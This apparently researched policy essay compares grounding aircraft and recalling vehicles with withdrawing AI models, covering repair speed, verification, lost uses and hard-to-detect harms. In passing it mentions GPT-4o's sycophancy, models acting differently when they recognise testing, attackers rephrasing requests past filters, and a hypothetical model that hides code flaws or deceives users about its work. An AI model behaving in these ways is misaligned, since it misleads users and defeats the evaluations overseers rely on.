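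The difference between aircraft and AI models is smaller than it looks. Twenty-nine days passed between the JetBlue incident and the alert, and airlines then repaired almost the whole affected fleet in three days. Updating every jet as soon as Airbus decided to would have saved three of those 32 days. Installation was not the slow part of the 737 MAX grounding either.

The Airbus case also shows that engineers can fix a fault quickly by reversing the change that introduced it, even if they don't know how the change caused it. EASA says that a software update introduced the weakness, but nobody has established exactly what happened on the JetBlue flight. Matthew Owens, a space physicist, said after the directive that it was still unknown whether radiation was responsible, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*. In May 2026, the software engineer Dewi Daniels wrote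 in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that outsiders could still only guess at the cause, though going back to L103+ had solved the problem.

They need a good reason to blame that change. Only one incident was known in a fleet of thousands, so the lack of a second since the rollback proves little. Airbus's analysis is better evidence because it found the weakness in L104 but not in earlier versions.

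EASA ordered aircraft grounded even though the repair was easy, and it acted on the basis of a "possible contributing factor". This caution caused little disruption because the quick repair meant most airlines lost only a few hours' use of each jet. Similarly, if an AI provider can fix a model in a day, withdrawing it for that day disrupts users little, so an authority could reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need for a long shutdown. This holds only if the authority can check the fix and lift the order almost as fast as the provider can make the repair.

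The order also continued to apply after the rollback. It prohibited airlines from putting L104 back on the affected aircraft, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced it in July, kept that prohibition. The new directive also accepted other computers that did not have the fault and required airlines to amend their flight manuals. OpenAI sensibly promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, but EASA's prohibition was binding on every airline, whether or not the airline agreed.

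### Recalls by software update

Road vehicles fall between aircraft and served models. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls of vehicles with safety defects, and a recall can now consist of only a software update. The driverless taxi company Waymo is especially similar to the provider of a served model because it owns all its vehicles and can see which software each one runs.

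In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software already had a feature to keep the taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes classified a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the taxi drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

According to Waymo's filing, reproduced in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October, and on 30 October the company decided to correct it without waiting for the next regular release. It validated the correction, then installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

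| Case | Start of the count | Days to detect and decide | Days to deploy | Exposure time saved if deployment were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | End of release, 25 April 2025 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Airbus A320 family | JetBlue incident, 30 October 2025 | 29 | 3 | 9% |
| Waymo and school buses | First known case, 22 September 2025 | 38 | 18 | 32% |

For Airbus and Waymo, the count omits the time between the release of the faulty software and the first known incident, so the true percentages are lower. Waymo could send software to its whole fleet remotely, but it took longer to deploy its fix than the airlines did with their cables. Waymo spent much of that time validating the fix and introducing it gradually, which reduces the risk of giving every vehicle a new fault.

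Waymo had updated every affected vehicle before it filed the recall on 10 December, but it still had to account for the defect. It told NHTSA which software versions were faulty, that 3,067 vehicles had run them, what had gone wrong and when, and how the remedy differed. It did not need to notify owners because it owned all the vehicles. When Waymo recalled taxis in 2026 because they might drive into standing water, it restricted service in bad weather as a stopgap, and NHTSA (2026) told it to file an amended report describing the final remedy. OpenAI chose for itself what to tell the public about GPT-4o, and although its account was frank, another provider might have said nothing.

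When Waymo announced its school bus recall, it said its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, some of them after the update.

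The violation on 12 January seems to have had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi stopped for the bus, which was picking up children, and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's update may have worked as intended that morning without preventing the violation.

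In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total is not public, and the incident rate could still have fallen, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update and the period afterwards was longer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. But nearly a year after the company finished installing the fix, NHTSA still did not know whether it was adequate.

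A second Waymo fault led to something closer to a grounding. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles whose software might let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). It restricted their operations while it worked on a remedy, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The problem returned that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

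California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways two days later. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had continued despite corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problem. At the end of November the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and had no lasting remedy for the freeway fault, so it was keeping them off freeways.

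Waymo had updated every vehicle remotely, but the update did not work well enough, and nobody knew of an earlier version that was safe in those conditions. Fast updates do not help in such a case, and the authority has to stop the dangerous activity until a better fix exists. California's ban is still open to question. Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo says its taxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, passengers who switched to ordinary cars may have been in more danger, though the ban also protected road workers, who had not chosen to take the risk.

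Tesla's much larger recall of December 2023 covered 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system whose controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent out an update, and the following April NHTSA opened a query into whether it had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, in tests with the car's camera covered, the agency found no difference between updated and older software in when driver warnings began.

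Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall. Frequent updates make a repair hard to evaluate, because the regulator may be testing a version that drivers no longer have. An AI provider that adjusts its model or filters every week would create the same problem.

Two years after the recall, 23,728 cars still had not received the remedy, according to the figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is only 1.2% of the recalled cars, and NHTSA knows the number because Tesla has to report it. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a corrected version just as quickly, but it could not install the correction on anyone's computer or count the people still using the old version, who might never replace it.

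### Why checking a fix can take longer than shipping it

NHTSA could test one part of Tesla's remedy by covering a camera and timing the car's warning. A general-purpose AI model accepts almost any request in any wording, so testers can only try a sample. To find a rare fault, they need a very large one.

If a provider sends a corrected model *n* independent requests, typical of what its users ask, and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show at that confidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, the provider needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. To show a rate below one in a million, it needs about 3 million, and a person or another program has to judge every answer correctly. If 71 million people each made one request a day, a model that failed once in a million requests would fail about 71 times a day. The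 provider can save effort by concentrating on the kind of request that revealed the fault, but it then learns little about how the model handles other requests.

Random samples are even less reassuring when the danger is misuse, because attackers look for the attempts that get through. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts, about the rate Anthropic reports for Fable 5's new classifier. If attempts are independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice a provider might notice and suspend the account first, so testers would have to check for that too.

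A correction can also disturb behaviour that nobody meant to change. OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery. At Waymo, a new way of predicting traffic turned a harmless courtesy towards buses into a traffic offence. The A320 fault also came from an update. Because a repair is itself an update, engineers have to retest what already worked as well as what they meant to fix.

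A rollback avoids much of this work, because the earlier version has already been through ordinary use. But that version may no longer be as safe as it was. Somebody may have published a jailbreak for it since, or customers may have built products that depend on the newer version and fail in unexpected ways without it. A rollback also leaves the danger in place if every earlier version has the fault, and if the danger is an ability that customers are paying for, removing it takes away much of what made the new model worth having.

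Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

Checking a fix can take days or weeks, and somebody must decide what people will use in the meantime. If the fault is mild, the provider can install a likely fix at once and watch what happens, as OpenAI did with its system prompt. If one failure could kill many people, the provider must not test the fix on the public. Users should have an earlier version that is known to be safe or, if there isn't one, no access at all. The provider loses money while its newest model is offline, which gives it a reason to declare the checks finished too soon. An outside authority can resist that pressure only if it has the staff and access to examine the fix itself.

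## Withdrawing a model that has countless uses

Regulators approve an aircraft for specific kinds of operation, which its flight manual lists along with limits on weight, speed and altitude. When they ground the type, they know which uses they are stopping. Airlines lose passenger and freight flights, but can move some of the passengers and freight to other aircraft. A general-purpose AI model has no such list. People use the same model to plan holidays, rewrite contracts and search programs for security holes, and its developer didn't approve it for any of these uses in particular.

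Because an AI model can have countless uses, a finding that it is unsafe may apply to only a small fraction of them, and an authority that withdraws the model causes losses that nobody has counted.

### What people use models for

OpenAI and Harvard researchers sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, practical guidance accounted for 29% of use, and seeking information and writing for 24% each. The mix had changed quickly from a year earlier, when writing accounted for 36% and seeking information for 14%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three uses still led in August 2026, but that making, analysing and finding images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 categories and reports that, within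 six months of signing up, people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which covers its chat product and an assistant called Cowork, classifies conversations by what they produce. About 17% produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more about medical matters, investments and their feelings. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The harm from withdrawing a model would therefore depend partly on the date.

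A short list of uses would leave out most of this activity. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude's website made up 19% of its traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier.

These statistics help an authority estimate what the public would lose, but they don't separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. An explanation of photosynthesis and an explanation of how to grow a pathogen both count towards the 17%. The figures also miss some of the people who would lose most. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out companies' accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use. A company may have built a product on the model for thousands of customers who have never heard of the model.

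### One ability in attack and defence

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how much the setting a model is used in can matter. Its engineers point a model at one file of the browser's code, tell it that the file contains a bug, and ask it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. Software then runs the test, so the engineers can discard reported bugs that the test doesn't confirm. They remove duplicates, judge how serious each bug is, and write and ship the fixes.

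Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of them, including 271 fixed in a single release, Firefox 150, and about a third of another 111 that Mozilla found internally. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the high-severity bugs. One of the bugs Mozilla has described publicly was 15 years old and another was 20.

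Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over a computer, and the 271 bugs were not 271 separate ways to do it. Mozilla also generally doesn't check whether a bug would work in a real attack. Its earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The increase since then is only partly due to the new model, because Mozilla also greatly improved its own methods.

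Anyone can read Firefox's code, so a criminal could give a model the same file and instruction that Mozilla does. The test the model returns could be the first step in either a repair or an attack, and a regulator who saw only the request and the answer could not tell which. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same difficulty about phishing emails.

The ability protects people only if somebody can act on the findings. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but a volunteer who maintains a small project alone may have no time to deal with the same kind of report.

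A withdrawal would have hurt Mozilla without stopping its work. The company says it can trivially swap a different model into its system, and it had already found serious bugs with publicly available models. It would presumably have found fewer bugs with a weaker model, and those it missed would have stayed in Firefox for someone else to find.

### The removal of GPT-4o

An airline with twenty grounded aircraft can list the flights it must cancel and the passengers booked on them. OpenAI had no comparable list when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. This was a commercial replacement rather than a grounding, but it is a well-documented example of what happens when a company suddenly withdraws a widely used model.

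GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested within hours of its removal, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said it had learned more about how people used the model day to day after first removing it, so it discovered some of what they depended on through the removal.

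OpenAI handled the second removal more gently, giving about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could still be a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and 0.1% of 700 million is 700,000. Developers could still use an older version through OpenAI's programming interface, but four days later the company removed the version that followed ChatGPT's updates.

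*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from the first nine days of the protests. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One user who treated the model as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 11.3% of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the week after GPT-5's release complained about GPT-4o's removal and the loss of control. Among these posts and those making two other kinds of complaint, about 30% involved therapy, companionship or another emotional tie.

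In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the protest for eight months and collected 61,846 posts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with the model, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

None of these figures measures how many users suffered a serious loss. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and all used a hashtag calling for GPT-4o's return, so people who switched without complaint hardly appear. The studies do show a kind of loss that OpenAI could not have seen in its usage statistics, because a conversation about a short story looks the same in a log whether the writer could use any model or has spent a year learning to work with GPT-4o.

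The loss is also hard to classify, because for some users the attachment that made losing GPT-4o painful may have been a reason to withdraw it. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study, one participant recalled the shock of losing GPT-4o and named emotional dependence on ChatGPT as the biggest concern. OpenAI presented reduced emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements.

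Removing a single function can also hurt users, because although most are unaffected, others may lose what they came for. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Wu found that 7.9% of classifiable posts were mainly about this or similar interventions. The companion app Replika once removed only erotic roleplay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which Replika's users showed stronger signs of loss than ChatGPT's users did after the switch to GPT-5.

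*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that people who treat a model as a partner resist its removal, so the best time to regulate such behaviour is before many of them become attached. Aviation regulators rarely face this resistance, because few passengers care which type of aircraft they fly on.

### What the June 2026 shutdown cost businesses

When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality, no authority published an estimate of what businesses would lose. MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are back* reports that customers in finance, healthcare, software and critical infrastructure lost, without warning, tools that were part of their daily operations, but it does not measure the damage. RAXXO Studios, a small business, says in *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it moved its automated work to Claude Opus 4.8.

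The damage was probably limited, because Anthropic had released both models only three days before the order and few customers could have built much that worked only with them. Customers who had put Fable 5 into an existing system could usually switch back to the previous model, and Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout. The outage is therefore a poor guide to the harm of withdrawing a model that businesses have used for a year.

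The harm from withdrawing a model could be much greater. Anthropic researchers interviewed people at 58 businesses for *Working with AI* (2026) and heard that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. A business that has done this may no longer have staff who know the old way of working. It may lose a few days to testing if it can switch to another model, but it may have no alternative if the withdrawal order covers every model with the dangerous ability.

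An authority could reduce this uncertainty before an emergency by having providers ask their larger customers which services depend on a model and how long each could manage without it. The answers would not cover individual users, such as someone who relies on GPT-4o to write a short story, but they might show that a hospital depends on the model.

### Blocking a function or withdrawing the model

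Many uses of a served model are harmless, so its provider may be able to block the dangerous ones and allow the rest. How well this works depends on how accurately a filter can separate them. As an invented example, suppose a model receives 1 billion requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 1 million, are hazardous. A filter catches 99% of the hazardous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others.

| Choice | Hazardous requests answered each day | Harmless requests blocked each day |
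|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Add the filter | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Withdraw the model | 0 | 999,000,000 |

Only about one in eleven of the requests the filter blocks is hazardous, because harmless requests outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1 and even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Still, the filter blocks 99% of hazardous requests and only 1% of harmless ones, while withdrawing the model would block them all.

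Severity decides whether the remaining 10,000 requests justify a withdrawal. Let *h* be the average harm from answering a hazardous request and *b* the average benefit of answering a harmless one. Compared with the filter, a withdrawal stops 10,000 more hazardous requests and about 989 million more harmless ones. It is the better choice if:

*h* ÷ *b* > 989,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or about 99,000

By the same method, adding the filter is better than leaving the model alone if *h* is more than about ten times *b*. The filter is the best of the three choices if *h* is between about ten and 99,000 times *b*.

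If a harmless answer is worth 10 cents to the person who asked, the filter is worth having once the average hazardous answer does more than about $1 of harm. Withdrawing the model becomes worthwhile when that average reaches about $9,900. If the hazard is fraud and the average hazardous answer leads to $500 of losses, the provider should filter. But suppose one in 10 million hazardous answers leads to an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The average harm is then $100,000, so the authority should withdraw the model, even though nearly every hazardous answer does no harm. At 10,000 hazardous answers a day, the filtered model would cause an epidemic about once every three years.

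However, nobody could measure a chance of one in 10 million in advance. If the true chance were one in a billion, the average harm would be $1,000 and the filter would be the better choice. For the worst dangers, experts' estimates may be a hundred times too high or too low, so an authority has to decide which error it would rather risk. It can reasonably lean towards withdrawal when the possible harm is irreversible and the loss of service is brief.

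Substitutes reduce both the harm and the benefit of a withdrawal. If harmless users and criminals replace the same share of what they lost, the two reductions cancel out and the threshold stays at 99,000. Attackers who rephrase a request until it gets through would raise the number of hazardous answers above 10,000, which would strengthen the case for withdrawal.

An average error rate also doesn't show which users the filter wrongly blocks. A filter against hacking would rarely block a request for a recipe. Suppose 2% of the harmless requests come from people doing legitimate security work and all the wrongful blocks fall on them. The filter would then refuse half of their requests, although its overall error rate was still 1%. Someone doing Mozilla's work would find such a model almost useless. The provider could exempt users after checking their identity and purpose, much as the government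 allowed trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 before the public got Fable 5 back, but this would help an established company more than an unknown volunteer.

### Medical devices with a stated use

Judging and withdrawing a product is much easier when it has one job, as medical software shows. In the United States, a company that sells a medical device, including one that uses AI, must state its intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration judges the device against that statement. A program approved to look for signs of stroke on brain scans is approved for that task alone. If it proves faulty, the company can recall it, which may mean correcting the program or removing it.

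In a hypothetical recall, an updated stroke program begins to miss small bleeds on scans from one make of scanner. The regulator can count the errors by running the program on old scans with known diagnoses. The company knows which hospitals bought the program and can tell them to stop using it with that scanner. Radiologists then read those scans without the program, so the hospitals can estimate how much longer patients will wait.

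The stated use determines what the regulator should test and what counts as an error, and it limits what the hospitals lose if the tool is withdrawn. If a worried patient shows the same scan to a general-purpose model, there may be no agreed standard for judging the answer, and the provider may never learn that it was wrong. Withdrawing the model to prevent such errors would also take it away from everyone who uses it for something else.

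Even a medical device with a fixed use can behave differently from one hospital to the next, because patients and equipment differ. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* points out that device monitoring therefore relies on hospitals, since the manufacturer cannot see their patients. It argues that the same is true of AI in general, and that organisations using a model need their own experts to watch for failures.

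The European Union's AI Act can give a general model something like a stated use, because a system's purpose and context determine whether it counts as high-risk. A bank that uses a general model to score loan applications has built a high-risk system, even if the model's developer never intended that use. A company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of a provider. An authority could then order the bank to stop scoring loans with the model, while a translator could keep using the same model. This works only for uses that somebody has declared or an official has discovered, so a manager who privately asks a chatbot which applicant to hire will probably escape notice.

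### Hazards that follow the model

Some faults appear in every setting, so filtering requests can't prevent them. A model that sometimes hides flaws in the code it writes, or deceives its users about what it has done, will do so for both a bank and a student. The size of the harm varies with the setting, but no customer wants the behaviour, so they lose nothing when it is removed. Such a fault is the closest match to a defect in an aircraft's design, and withdrawing the model makes sense if the provider has no safe version to offer.

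A few abilities, such as giving detailed help with making a biological weapon, are dangerous almost anywhere because the harm is extreme and hardly anyone has a good reason to use them. A vaccine laboratory might need some of the same knowledge, but it could apply for special access. The provider should first block such an ability, and an authority should withdraw the model if the block is too weak given the harm the ability could cause.

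Most of the uses described above belong in neither group. Finding software flaws, writing persuasive emails, answering medical questions and being warm towards lonely people can each help or hurt, depending on who uses the model and what they do next. An authority can deal with these uses better by restricting a particular product or group of users than by withdrawing the model from everyone. To find out what kind of hazard it faces, the authority could test the model in several products built on it. A fault that appears in all of them probably comes from the model, while one that appears in a single product more likely comes from that product's instructions, tools or users.

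The answer may change as models improve. Finding flaws protects Firefox because Mozilla can fix a bug and release the update before most attackers can exploit it. If a model could turn a newly found flaw into a working attack within minutes, even Mozilla might be too slow, and the ability would become dangerous wherever people run software they can't update immediately.

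## Harms that are spread thin instead of arriving as crashes

When an aircraft crashes, everyone knows something went wrong, and investigators can examine the wreck for the cause. Much of the harm people fear from AI models would be harder to notice. If a chatbot slightly worsened the mental health of millions of users, each breakdown or death would resemble others that happen every year without any chatbot. Sceptics therefore argue that a grounding power would have nothing to respond to. Their objection concerns the first step of a grounding, the finding, because an authority cannot order anyone to stop a harm it cannot detect.

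### Why two crashes were strong evidence

To judge how strong the evidence from the two 737 MAX crashes was, we need to know how many flights the type had made and how often ordinary airliners crash.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary 2020* (2021) lists two fatal crashes for the MAX, a rate of 7.12 per million departures, which implies about 281,000 departures. KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported 650,000 flights. Boeing's figure is probably better, because the company compiles it from airlines' reports.

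Estimates of the normal rate of fatal accidents also vary. The consulting firm To70 counted 0.18 per million flights of large passenger aircraft in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020). The Flight Safety Foundation, using Boeing's data for all commercial jets, gives 0.32 for 2005 to 2014. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) lists 51 fatal accidents in the decade to 2018 and 31.5 million departures in 2018 alone. Assuming 2018's traffic for all ten years gives a rate of 0.16, but airlines flew less in the earlier years, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

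Suppose the MAX was an ordinary aircraft and crashes happen independently of one another. If *m* is the number of crashes to expect, then:

chance of two or more crashes = 1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*)

| MAX flights | Normal fatal accidents per million flights | Expected crashes (*m*) | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 281,000 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 281,000 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.4% |
| 650,000 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.6% |
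| 650,000 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.9% |

If the expected number of crashes is rounded to 0.1, the chance is about one in 200. Under the assumptions most favorable to Boeing, it is still only one in 50.

This is the chance that an ordinary type would crash twice, which differs from the chance that the MAX was ordinary. To calculate the second, we also need to know how common dangerous designs are. Suppose, as an invented example, that one new type in 20 has a flaw serious enough to cause two crashes on average in its first 281,000 flights. After two crashes, the chance that the type has such a flaw rises from 5% to about 87%. That figure would be lower if flawed types were rarer, but a regulator would still have good reason to worry.

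One crash is much weaker evidence than two. An ordinary aircraft type with 0.1 expected crashes has nearly a 10% chance of at least one. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's best evidence was the flight recorder data. The second crash followed a similar flight path, and two crashes would have been very unlikely by chance.

### The risk estimate after the first crash

FAA specialists completed a formal estimate of the danger on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash and three months before the second crash, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. They estimated that if Boeing did not correct MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing more than 2,900 people. The estimate already accounted for the emergency directive that told pilots how to respond.

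An FAA review board saw the estimate on 11 December, and the aircraft kept flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes.

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later defended the agency by saying that it uses estimates like the one for the MAX to decide how quickly a manufacturer must correct a fault, FlightGlobal reported. This defence has some merit. The estimate of 15 crashes covered 30 years without a correction, and the FAA expected a correction by July 2019. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would add up to about 200 such years. On these rough figures, the chance of another crash before the correction was about 2%.

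But the estimate assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired, and the House Transportation Committee considered this far too optimistic. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had reacted too slowly in a simulator to save the aircraft, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. By December 2018 the FAA knew of two crews who had faced the fault in flight, both without the new instructions, and one had crashed. If one crew in five had failed instead of one in 100, the chance of another crash by July would have been about one in three.

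After the second crash, while officials waited for more data, an FAA engineer estimated in a draft analysis that the risk of death was 13 times the agency's standard, KTVZ reported. The FAA told FlightGlobal that an analysis completed on 12 March supported its decision to ground the MAX the next day.

Visible harm was not enough to ground the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had a wreck, a likely cause and a forecast of thousands of deaths, but it still judged that the aircraft could fly until Boeing finished the correction. An authority over AI would have to make the same judgement about harm that is much harder to see.

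### A harm that disappears into the background

Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot heavily and that it raises their risk of suicide by 5%. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives a US suicide rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people for 2024, and *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) gives 14.1 for 2023. At a rate of 14, about 1,400 of the 10 million would die by suicide in a year without the chatbot, and the chatbot would add about 70 deaths a year.

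Even if nothing changed, the total would vary from year to year by chance. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is about the square root of the expected number. Here the standard deviation is 37, so the 70 extra deaths come to 1.9 standard deviations. Statisticians usually want at least two before they take a difference seriously, and more when they are checking many possible harms at once.

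The size of the signal follows a simple rule:

extra deaths in standard deviations = relative increase × √(expected deaths)

The MAX had two crashes when an ordinary aircraft type would have had about 0.1, a twentyfold increase. With the chatbot, the increase is only 5%, so detecting it requires observing a very large number of people.

If 100 million people used the chatbot heavily, it would cause 700 deaths a year on top of the 14,000 expected without it. That is about twice the number of people killed in the two MAX crashes combined. The increase is 5.9 standard deviations, so chance alone would almost never produce it.

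But the excess still wouldn't show that the chatbot was responsible, because its users may come from groups with higher suicide rates. Among Americans aged 75 and over, Garnett and Zehner report 40.7 suicides per 100,000 men in 2023 and 5.1 per 100,000 women. If researchers assumed that half of a chatbot's users in that age group were men, but the true share was just over 53%, the users' suicide rate would be 5% higher than expected even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers can correct for age and sex, but correcting for loneliness, debt or undiagnosed illness is much harder, and people with these troubles may be especially likely to talk to a chatbot at night.

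The calculation also assumes that somebody knows which of the dead were heavy users, which death certificates do not record. An official with only the national total would have to find 70 extra deaths among about 49,000. In 2025 that total rose by nearly 250, according to provisional figures in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). A change of that size needs no special explanation, and it is more than three times the effect of the imagined chatbot on 10 million users.

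### What researchers know about chatbots and mental health

The 5% in this example is invented, and nobody has measured the real effect. It could be larger, zero or negative. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and may have helped prevent suicides.

The largest numbers come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week:

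| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number among 700 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |

The last column is based on 700 million weekly users, a number ChatGPT passed in July 2025. Some people appear in more than one row.

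These estimates show that many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused the distress. Suicidal thoughts are common enough that any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who experience them. In the United States alone, an estimated 2.9 million people aged 12 or over reported a suicide attempt in 2024, according to *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*. To find out whether ChatGPT leaves people worse off, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

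The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges, because small errors matter a great deal when counting something rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. Clinicians who rated the model's answers in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A randomised trial deals with the problem that people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial with 981 people, recruited online and paid $100 each. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

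The assigned conditions had mixed effects. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so, as in a survey, lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not compare using one with not using one.

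No trial of this size could detect a rise in suicides, because the expected number among 981 people over four weeks is about 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase, researchers would have to follow about 46 million people in each of two groups for a year.

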